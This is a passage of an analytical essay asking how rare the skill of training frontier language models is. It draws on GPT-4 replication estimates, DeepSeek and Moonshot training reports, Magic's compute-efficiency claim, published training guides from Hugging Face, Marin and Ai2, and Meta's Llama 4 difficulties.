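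Hardware has improved too. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. The original run took 90 to 100 days. A run of that size would now use a little over a day of the site's full capacity, so a bad guess wastes much less time. Unlike Meta's team, a team with this much compute could try several guesses at once and keep the best, so it would need less of the judgment required to guess right the first time.

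A team repeating the run would also know that it can be done. Selsam said that just learning that someone else has succeeded makes a problem far easier, because much of the difficulty is having enough conviction to try.

Most of the fall in the number of people needed probably comes from the inherited code, data and machines. Experienced people work faster, but experience alone can't let one person do the work of dozens. If the code, data and machines now do that work, OpenAI turned a great deal of skill into tools within three years. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, about 32 months before Paino's estimate.

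But the estimate doesn't show that the remaining skill is common. The five to ten people would come from OpenAI's own staff and might well include those who built the tools. A proper test would give the same code, data and cluster to ten good engineers from elsewhere, and no lab has reported doing that. If they failed, that would mean the skill was still in people's heads. A small team also makes the knowledge easier to move, since a rival would need to hire only a few people, provided they could rebuild what they left behind.

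### Going first and repeating

A first attempt means making a model work at a size, or by a method, that nobody has yet shown to work, while a repeat means reaching a result that someone has already reached. A lab repeating its own work has its old code and data, but an outsider such as DeepSeek has to rely on published methods, its own experiments and the knowledge that success is possible.

Going first also requires choosing what to attempt without evidence that it will pay off. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled that the company's early bet on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was unpopular. He said existing methods were going well, and people asked why the company should invest in something else. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs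 Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that reasoning took OpenAI years to develop but reached its rivals within a few months.

GPT-4 took longer to match. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* argued that OpenAI was hiding the design because others could replicate it, and predicted that Google, Meta, Anthropic and several more would catch up soon. Several did in 2024, at least 16 months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. Rivals also needed a big enough cluster, so the delay doesn't measure skill alone. Reasoning was cheaper to copy. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses illustrative costs of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and $2 million for its post-training, the stage where the reasoning methods apply.

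Each new first attempt is a different task and needs different skills. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would need software that keeps running when parts fail. Selsam was more concerned that compute was growing faster than the supply of good text, and estimated that people learn language from at least 100,000 times less text than models do. Selsam expected many small improvements of 10% or 20% each. Someone has to find each one, and it would take seven gains of 10% to nearly double what a model learns from the same data.

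### OpenAI's later runs

The GPT-4.5 run succeeded technically, and its loss fell about as the scaling laws had predicted. The model did less well as a product. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. OpenAI wrote in its paper that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours.

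SemiAnalysis later claimed, in a sentence quoted on Hacker News, that none of OpenAI's full-scale pretraining runs after GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had led to a new frontier model that the company "broadly deployed". OpenAI did complete GPT-4.5 after GPT-4o, which fits the claim if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as "broadly deployed", so the claim doesn't show that OpenAI had lost the ability to do such runs. Competing demands for compute are a good alternative explanation. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that companies lacked the compute to enlarge pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training gave better returns.

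Still, Chen said in December 2025 that OpenAI, with a research staff of about 500, had spent the previous half year "building that muscle of pre-training" and putting together a "superstar team" for it. The remark suggests that the company's pretraining needed rebuilding, which is notable because Chen was speaking shortly after Google released Gemini 3 and had every reason to sound confident. Perhaps OpenAI's tools were enough to repeat GPT-4, but its ability to go further had weakened from lack of practice. The remark would fit equally well with a simple shift of staff and money back to pretraining.

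GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. It was OpenAI's largest training run and its first on more than 100,000 GPUs, at the Stargate site in Texas. Brockman told Stratechery that using so much compute was an engineering challenge, and that preparing infrastructure for new hardware takes many months and sometimes a year. He gave no headcount and declined to discuss the model's internal details. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that other AI models played a significant part in supervising the training, which would make a headcount harder to compare with those for earlier runs.

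## DeepSeek and later newcomers: matching leading labs from outside

Several outside companies have come within months of the leading labs, without any of the code, data and machines that a small OpenAI team would use to repeat GPT-4. This is the main evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck claim, because if that version were true, outsiders should fail or arrive years late. How strong the evidence is depends on how these companies caught up.

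### How GPT-3 spread

In 2022 Ben Cottier studied how other groups came to match GPT-3. The summary of that work, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta was the first group to succeed in an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, and its OPT-175B came out 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but failed.

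Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, and had mainly lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. Across the field, compute was the biggest obstacle and expertise the second biggest, but both were shrinking. Cottier estimated that the core team fell from 25 people for GPT-3 to 11 for OPT-175B, and the cost of the final training run from about $12 million to $1.7 million. Better chips explain much of the saving, and public software had made the engineering easier.

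Cottier also treated skill and money as partly interchangeable, using a simple model:

$$Q = \frac{B\,U}{C\,D\,K}$$

Q is the number of operations available for the final run, and B is the compute budget. C is the list price of an operation on a rented chip working at full speed, and D is the fraction of that price the team actually pays. The team's skill affects the other two terms, U and K. U is the share of the chips' full speed that the team's code achieves. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so a team with many failed attempts has a high K.

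In Cottier's examples, a top team runs its chips at half their peak speed (U = 0.5) and spends twice the cost of the final run in total, including trials (K = 2). A less experienced team might manage 30% of peak speed (U = 0.3) and spend five times the cost of the final run (K = 5). At the same prices, the second team needs about four times the budget for the same model. Cottier estimated that only three to seven labs had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, but that with $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them would be enough.

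These are rough guesses about one generation of models. But if they are roughly right, a newcomer with enough money can make up for a shortage of skill by spending more.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Two years later, it was still reasonable to doubt this. In an interview published as *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that closed models were well ahead of open ones and pulling away. Schneider asked whether a government that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails would have all it needed. Wang thought it would not, because training extremely large models depended on "hard-won expertise" in managing clusters of GPUs.

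That December DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best closed models. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800s, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. All of the training together took 2.788 million GPU hours. The team recovered from any loss spikes without going back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas Meta's engineers had gone back repeatedly while training OPT-175B.

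At $2 per GPU hour, the training cost $5.576 million. This famous figure is easy to misread. It covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek stated, excludes earlier research and trial runs, so K in Cottier's terms remains unknown.

V3's smooth run also partly repeated earlier work, because DeepSeek had already tested the model's two main design features in its predecessor, V2. These were a memory-saving form of attention called MLA and DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts. V3 also had new elements, including 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek believed nobody had yet shown to work on a model this large.

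Another new element shows how much an outsider can learn from such a report. In a mixture of experts, the router may send most tokens to a few experts, which overloads some GPUs and leaves others idle. The usual cure adds a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert i an adjustable bias and had the router pick the experts with the highest value of

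$$s_i + b_i$$

where s is the router's score for that expert and b is the bias. After each step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount γ and raises that of every underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose many tokens score 0.60 for a busy expert and 0.58 for an idle one, and γ is 0.001. The difference closes by 0.002 per step, so after about ten steps the router begins sending those tokens to the idle expert. The bias affects only the choice of experts. The weight given to each chosen expert's output still depends on s.

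A competent engineer could implement this rule in an afternoon, though somebody still has to choose γ. In its model Kimi K3, Moonshot AI later replaced the rule with one that calculates the allocation directly from the router's scores, which removed that choice as well.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI announced o1, the first such model. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, but the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that R1 displayed the reasoning behind its answers, which was unusual at the time. This made it easy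 for others to learn from R1, whereas DeepSeek had not been able to see o1's full reasoning.

### Learning from one model to the next

DeepSeek reused much of V3 in its next big model, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the team describes its changes to the architecture and adds that everything not mentioned follows V3. The team also kept most of V3's data processing and used reinforcement learning settings close to those of earlier work. Each finished model therefore gives the team a tested starting point for the next, as GPT-4 did for OpenAI's trials before GPT-4.5.

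But V4 also had a new form of attention, new connections between layers and a new optimizer, and the loss spikes came back. Returning to a checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers noticed that the spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these values worse. They found two remedies, one of which caps the values inside each expert, mostly at 10.

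The other, anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for each step using a slightly older copy of the parameters and does the rest of the computation with the current ones. The router then can't react immediately to a sudden change elsewhere in the network, so it and the rest of the network are less likely to destabilize each other. Training takes about 20% longer while anticipatory routing is on, so the software waits until it detects a spike, goes back a short way in training, turns it on, and later returns to normal training.

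DeepSeek admitted that why these techniques work "remains an open question". So although the team had trained V3 without any rollbacks, it still had to find fixes by experiment once it changed the recipe. Its experience did not prevent the spikes, but it may well have helped the engineers find the cause. The remedies are now public.

Moonshot went through a similar sequence, from the trial that led to QK-clip, to *Kimi K2*, and then to K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released a year after K2. Moonshot AI estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the new recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Few engineers are good at this, so a newcomer whose own model can do it has one fewer rare skill to hire for.

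The two companies also borrowed from each other. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, the optimizer Moonshot had used for K2, and Moonshot's K3 includes a variant of DeepSeek's MLA. Neither company had to rediscover the other's idea, but each still had to make it work in its own model.

### How far behind the newcomers are

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the same model about eight months behind overall.

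The choice of tests may explain much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally include its questions in the training data, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

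Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months. The gap between open-weight and closed models is a slightly different measure, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI put that gap at four months on average since January 2026. On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). In the institute's tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier.

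Kimi K3 then seemed to close most of the remaining gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in one popular ranking, but Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed both models overall. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30.

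K3's performance was uneven, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. CAISI also found K3 well behind on exploiting software flaws, but based that estimate on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. All these comparisons predate GPT-6 Astra.

More open models have followed. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi K2, uses only 23 billion parameters per token but scored nearly as high as Claude Sonnet 5 on a test of using software tools. It ranked second among open models, behind GLM-5.2, on five other such tests.

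### Papers, distillation and hiring

A gap of several months is much smaller than one would expect if the strongest version of the bottleneck claim were true. But if the newcomers had help, the small gap could make them look more skilled than they are. They are also short of compute. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Its essay covers three ways such labs might keep up.

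Newcomers could invent better methods faster than the leaders. A failed run costs a small lab less, so it has less to lose by trying risky ideas. But Epoch AI doubts that this is enough, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

The second option is to copy the leaders' methods, which can be fast. Within seven months, and with little public information, a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's method in about two weeks. But the leaders can also copy the newcomers, more easily when the newcomers publish.

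Copying also takes time, even for a lab with all the necessary skill. Epoch AI imagines a lab that understands a rival's method on the day of release and then needs three months to train its own model. In that case, training time alone could account for nearly half of an average lag of seven months.

The third way is distillation, the training on a rival's outputs that Schulman described. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and alleged that MiniMax used at least 10 million exchanges to do it. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, 10 million exchanges would total 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models.

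The smaller models distilled from R1 gained only part of its ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and considers it the most convincing of the three explanations.

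Lambert, of Interconnects, agrees that 100 billion tokens from Claude could noticeably improve post-training, but thinks a lab needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to make a model reason well in many settings. Whether distillation explains the gap was still an open question in September 2026, when Lambert discussed it with Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). They also discussed what Chinese job postings reveal about the labs. Job postings are a useful supplement to technical reports, which cover finished work, because they show which skills a lab wants more of.

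The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploiting software than at other tasks. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for exploits, because a model trained on their answers would then have few examples to learn from.

Distillation can therefore inflate a newcomer's test scores, which makes them weaker evidence of skill than they look. It helps much less with the training run itself. Claude's answers to millions of ordinary prompts would not have kept V3 stable or led DeepSeek's engineers to anticipatory routing. These companies completed very large pretraining runs and could describe in detail what had gone wrong, which is better evidence that they have the skills shown in the OPT-175B logbook.

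Hiring people who already had the know-how probably helped Chinese labs, but it seems unlikely to fully explain how several of them matched the leading labs. Wang said in 2024 that know-how spread among American labs through departing staff and "San Francisco parties", which were presumably less useful to a company in Hangzhou. Chinese labs could recruit researchers returning from the United States, but Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay there.

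### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Magic, a small US company that wants to automate coding and AI research, reported in September 2026 that it had matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. This raises the question of how much compute a good training recipe can save.

Magic's *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) estimates the operations in a training run as six times the active parameters times the tokens. For V4-Pro, that is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A fiftieth of this is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and Magic puts its cost at about $0.5 million. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times that compute, and the model did better than every open pretrained model Magic tested. Magic calculates that a model this good would cost over $100 million to train with DeepSeek's recipe.

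Magic compared the models by how well they predicted text they had not seen:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

P is the probability the model gives to the actual text. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. On private code, V4-Pro scored 0.202, equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of about 87% on average. Magic's smaller run also scored 0.202, and its larger run scored 0.194. For this comparison, Magic bought private code from startups, removed passages that overlapped with its training data, and asked another company to check the rival models' scores.

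Still, the factor of 50 is less certain than the match itself. Ten times more compute lowered the score on code by only 0.008, so an error of 0.002 would change the estimated saving by a factor of about 1.8. The saving also depends heavily on the subject, at 120-fold for computer science papers and 21-fold for mathematics papers. Magic deliberately gave less weight to topics such as local news, sport and famous people, so some of the saving comes from not learning things that DeepSeek's model did learn. Predicting text well is also only the first stage of making a useful assistant.

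Even a 20-fold saving in compute would be remarkable, and Magic achieved its gain without a leading lab's cluster. The work was slow. Magic's first attempts to scale up, after a small model in late 2024, "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and the team had to fix stability problems and bugs before it could work on efficiency. It attributes the gain to tens of changes in the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Twenty changes that each saved about 18% of the compute would together reduce it by a factor of about 50. Magic has not published the recipe, and knowing these four categories would not help a rival much.

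This result suggests that a small team can develop the skill by itself. But it also suggests that the skill has a far larger effect than Cottier's factor of four, which covers only how well a team carries out a given recipe, while Magic's factor includes finding a better one.

### What outsiders could and could not copy

DeepSeek and Moonshot could copy published methods and aim for results that others had shown to be possible. They could also have used rivals' answers to improve their own models. But they had to run their own expensive experiments to develop the judgment needed when a new combination of methods failed at full size. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. These companies developed that judgment on their own within a few years, which fits Collins's remark that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help.

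Going first has been harder. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. A newcomer that mostly repeats such work can stay a few months behind without ever taking the lead. Magic may be an exception. Its recipe is unpublished, so other labs' attempts to match it would test how rare its skill is. If they report similar savings within a year or so without hiring Magic's staff, capable teams can rediscover its secret. If they try hard and fail, that would be much better evidence for rare skill than anything in DeepSeek's history.

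## Published training guides: how much can be written down

Magic has kept its recipe secret, but other organisations publish nearly everything they can about how they trained a model, so that people who have never done it can learn. The most ambitious attempt is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which covers SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens with 384 GPUs over nearly a month. Hugging Face wanted to include the failures that papers leave out. Tunstall, a member of the team, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

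### Testing one change at a time

Hugging Face advises teams to start from a model that already works, because other people have already found its weak points and fixed them. Moonshot did this when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture. The rule for changing such a baseline is "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps". A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it saves memory, makes the model faster or makes training more stable without reducing performance too much.

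The tests are ablations, short training runs that differ from the baseline in one respect. Hugging Face mostly trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on one machine with eight GPUs. It also ran some tests on the full 3-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens. When a change helps, the team adds it to the baseline and tests the next change against the new version.

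Some results would have been hard to guess. Training on scientific papers can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow. Published research recommended making code a quarter of the data, but when Hugging Face tried this, its trial models did significantly worse on English tests, so it used 10% code instead.

SmolLM3 took more than 100 ablations. The ablations and debugging used 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Total compute was therefore about 1.6 times that of the main run. This ratio is Cottier's K, and it is slightly below the 2 he assumed for a top team. But the figure excludes the work on SmolLM2, the smaller predecessor whose recipe the team started from.

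The method's main weakness is that the trials are short. Hugging Face is confident about rejecting a change that hurts in a small trial, but wants longer training before accepting one that helps. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) show how long that can take in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, which compares learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006 for the second generation of OLMo, Ai2's series of fully open models. The higher rate gave a lower loss until well past 200 billion tokens, when the lower rate overtook it. After the team had reduced both rates to zero, as developers normally do at the end of training, the two models were about equally good. Comparing the losses after 45 billion tokens would therefore have wrongly favored the higher rate.

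### The SmolLM3 restart

The ablations didn't prevent trouble in the real run. Within hours of the launch, training slowed dramatically. The 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled the shared storage, which kept moving parts of it to slower storage. The engineers copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine with the data already loaded, but sharp drops in speed continued.

The team found that the drops also occurred on any single machine they tried, which ruled out broken hardware. The drops got smaller when they set the software to run for fewer steps. The cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs, which was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. Short trials had never exposed this. The team switched to the loader it had used for SmolLM2, and then the loss became noisy. The noise reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug from a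 few years earlier, so they checked and found that this loader read long documents straight through, which meant one bad file could fill a whole batch.

The worst fault appeared after about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling smoothly, but SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mixture. SmolLM3 didn't fit in one GPU's memory, so the software split its weight matrices between two GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each GPU filled its part with random numbers, but a bug made both use the same random seed, so the two parts began with correlated numbers and the model learned less well.

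The engineers suspected the splitting because they had already tested almost everything else that differed from SmolLM2. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without splitting, and the split version was clearly worse. They found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, then restarted the run from the beginning. Without the restart, they expected to end up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

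The ablations had missed this bug because the 3-billion-parameter trials also used tensor parallelism. The baseline and every candidate had the same fault, so comparing them couldn't reveal it. The team needed an outside reference, which it had only because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints. Newcomers can now use other developers' checkpoints. Hugging Face suggests asking for them, and the *K2-Horizon* team has published 380, along with the logs of 58 training runs. Someone who has read the playbook would know to check the seeds and, more usefully, to compare early test scores with those of a known model. Without that comparison, a newcomer could easily have finished the run without noticing the bug.

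### What Marin and Ai2 could have learned by reading

Marin took almost the opposite approach to Hugging Face, starting with the best recipe it had and changing the run as it went along. Its record of training an 8-billion-parameter model includes the kinds of mistakes that papers rarely report. For about 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin used Llama 2's settings for encoding word positions when it meant to use Llama 3's. It also mistakenly reversed a formula for averaging the model's weights, so in early evaluations the averaged model performed almost the same as the ordinary one.

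The instability in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is the most useful case for judging how much reading can help. The team eventually fixed it with QK-norm, a remedy Ai2 had already published. Marin had even copied its network dimensions from Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, but left out the QK-norm. The team had considered using it, but Marin's own 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it, and Meta seemed to have trained larger models without it too. Marin later blamed "hubris". The team added QK-norm after 80,000 steps and kept the rest of the weights. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped spiking.

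A newcomer could have avoided this by reading, and might have found it easier than Marin did, because with no successes of their own they would have had less reason to depart from Ai2's recipe.

Marin had two more problems near the end of the same run, and both are in the public record for others to check. A cached dataset contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Surprisingly, this lowered the model's score under the usual prompt, to about 22 points below the weakest rival, because the model had learned the questions in a different format. The other problem was shuffling, which had also troubled Hugging Face. Marin chose the training example for position x with the formula

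$$p(x) = (a\,x + b) \bmod N$$

where N is the number of examples and a and b are fixed whole numbers. This uses every example exactly once as long as a and N have no common factor. But if a is 3 and N is a million, each example comes from only three places after the last, so thousands in a row come from the same part of the dataset. Marin changed to a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

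Ai2's own failure was in OLMo-0424, the model before OLMo 2, whose loss spiked so often that the team couldn't have trained a larger version the same way. Walsh and colleagues traced this to several causes, one of which was a single number in the optimizer. Leaving out some details, Adam changes each parameter by

$$\Delta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, and √v is the gradient's typical recent size. ε prevents division by zero, so it should be tiny. Ai2 had set it to 10⁻⁵. For a parameter whose gradients are typically around 10⁻⁶, this value shrinks the step to about an eleventh of its proper size, while an ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves it almost unchanged. With the smaller value, the gradients settled much sooner and the loss fell faster.

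The smaller value was already the default in PyTorch, but some popular programs for training language models used the larger one by default. A newcomer who sensibly borrowed an established codebase might have inherited a fault that they would have avoided, by luck, if they had written simple PyTorch code. Anyone who reads the OLMo 2 report can now fix it in seconds.

Copying a list of good settings is still risky. For OLMo 2, Ai2 set the standard deviation of the initial random parameters to 0.02 and found this more stable than its previous scheme. The same value had ruined BigScience's trials with a model more than twice as wide. BigScience's formula would give about 0.009 for a model as wide as OLMo 2 32B. Both teams accurately reported what worked for them, but a reader with a third design has to judge which one to follow or run a test.

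Published findings can also conflict. Walsh and colleagues saw no difference when they replaced a normalisation step that had no trainable parameters with one that did. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that trainable parameters in this step greatly reduced one type of spike. It also found that skipping the batches that triggered such spikes, as Google had done with PaLM, only delayed the next ones. The models tested were small, with 162 million parameters in the main example, so the result may not hold for a model of PaLM's size.

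### How many people a written method needs

Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2, gives some idea of how much work a good write-up can save. The project had more than 20 authors and went through about 1,000 checkpoints, using 100 to 600 GPUs for four to five months. Lambert, who worked on it, estimated in Interconnects that two to four focused engineers could apply the approach afterwards, and that new work takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

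Ai2 reused the recipe for OLMo 2 with only small changes, so it works on more than one base model. But this was the same institute and some of the same people. Hugging Face similarly estimates that two or three people with enough compute could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. Both estimates come from experienced people, who may not notice how much of their own knowledge they would add to the written instructions. Hugging Face also calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

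Some companies sell what a guide can't provide. MosaicML sold software and computing power for customers to train their own language models, and Databricks agreed to buy the company for $1.3 billion in 2023. DatologyAI prepares training data for other companies. Amazon launched Nova Forge in December 2025. It lets customers start from a partly trained Amazon model and mix their own data with Amazon's, so they get a custom model without starting a large run from scratch.

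### What the guides leave out

The most obvious gap is scale. Hugging Face's earlier guide to running large clusters drew on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. OpenAI used about 200 times as many GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. The guides also rely mostly on data that anyone can download, and they can't offer much information about the private data that frontier labs collect or buy.

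The *K2-Horizon* release narrows these gaps. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters. The team published its code for reinforcement learning and the programs that produced its data, which open projects rarely release. It also described exactly how its software responds to loss spikes. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checks the recent losses. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and goes above 1.2 at least once, the software restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike.

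Near step 199,500 of the first phase, this rule wasn't enough. The loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. It kept spiking at nearly the same place after restarts until the engineers went back 3,500 steps. Another spike followed about 1,000 steps later. The run restarted from one checkpoint more than 40 times and got past the problem only after someone went back another 500 steps. The team deliberately set no limit on restarts because repeated failures alert an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back". The team rolled the model back 40 times during pretraining but gives no rule for choosing how far to go.

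Reinforcement learning depends even more on trial and error. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on up to 1,024 GPUs. The team spent about 47 days on pretraining and its follow-up stages, mostly applying a recipe it had already chosen. It then spent about nine days on post-training, running each stage several times with different settings. The timetable leaves out the research that produced the recipe.

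The team then continued the reinforcement learning and got a better model, which it released as Olmo 3.1. So even people who had documented every stage hadn't known when to stop. When to abandon a run is just as hard to write down. Hugging Face threw away a trillion tokens of training, while Marin kept 2.7 trillion and repaired the model. Both choices seem right, because Hugging Face's fault had affected the model from its first step and Marin could replace the faulty part. But Hugging Face's general advice is only that the decision depends on how serious the problem is and what caused it.

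### Data improvements and model improvements

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure which published advances had helped most. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public dataset. They trained small models on different combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of roughly 44.

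Patel and Han used only public recipes and datasets, so their gain measures what people have already published, and any reader can get all of it. It doesn't show that most of the unwritten skill is in data work, but it does show that published recipes and datasets can pass on a great deal of progress.

The experiments were also tiny, using at most 10¹⁹ operations. Magic estimates that DeepSeek used about a million times more to train V4-Pro. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit especially from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can probably learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main value of better model recipes was making much larger runs possible. Their measure can't capture this, because few of the problems that threaten a huge run occur in a tiny one.

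Data work does involve judgment. Marin found that adding supposedly high-quality text, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, didn't improve test scores until it also added FLAN, a collection of worked tasks. The best mixture was 70% ordinary training data, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text. When the team used 30% FLAN and no high-quality text, the model did worse than on ordinary data alone. Nobody could have predicted these results from the datasets' names, but short experiments were enough to reveal them.

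This makes skill with data a good candidate for automation. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. Earlier attempts to automate choosing data mixtures were disappointing, and Hugging Face got better results from its own ablations than from two published methods. But those methods used fixed formulas, whereas an AI agent could read the public guides and design its own experiments.

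## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign: how many people have the skill and what they cost

A company that can't learn enough from published guides can try to hire people who already know the work. Meta did this in the summer of 2025, offering pay that suggested such people were extremely rare. It did so even though it had already trained OPT-175B and then the Llama models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model when it came out in 2024.

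### Llama 4 and the Behemoth run

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The mid-sized version, Maverick, almost immediately reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. According to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*, researchers then noticed that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation rather than the model it had released. VentureBeat later reported that Maverick scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading models of early 2026 scored 57. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, but eventually scrapped it.

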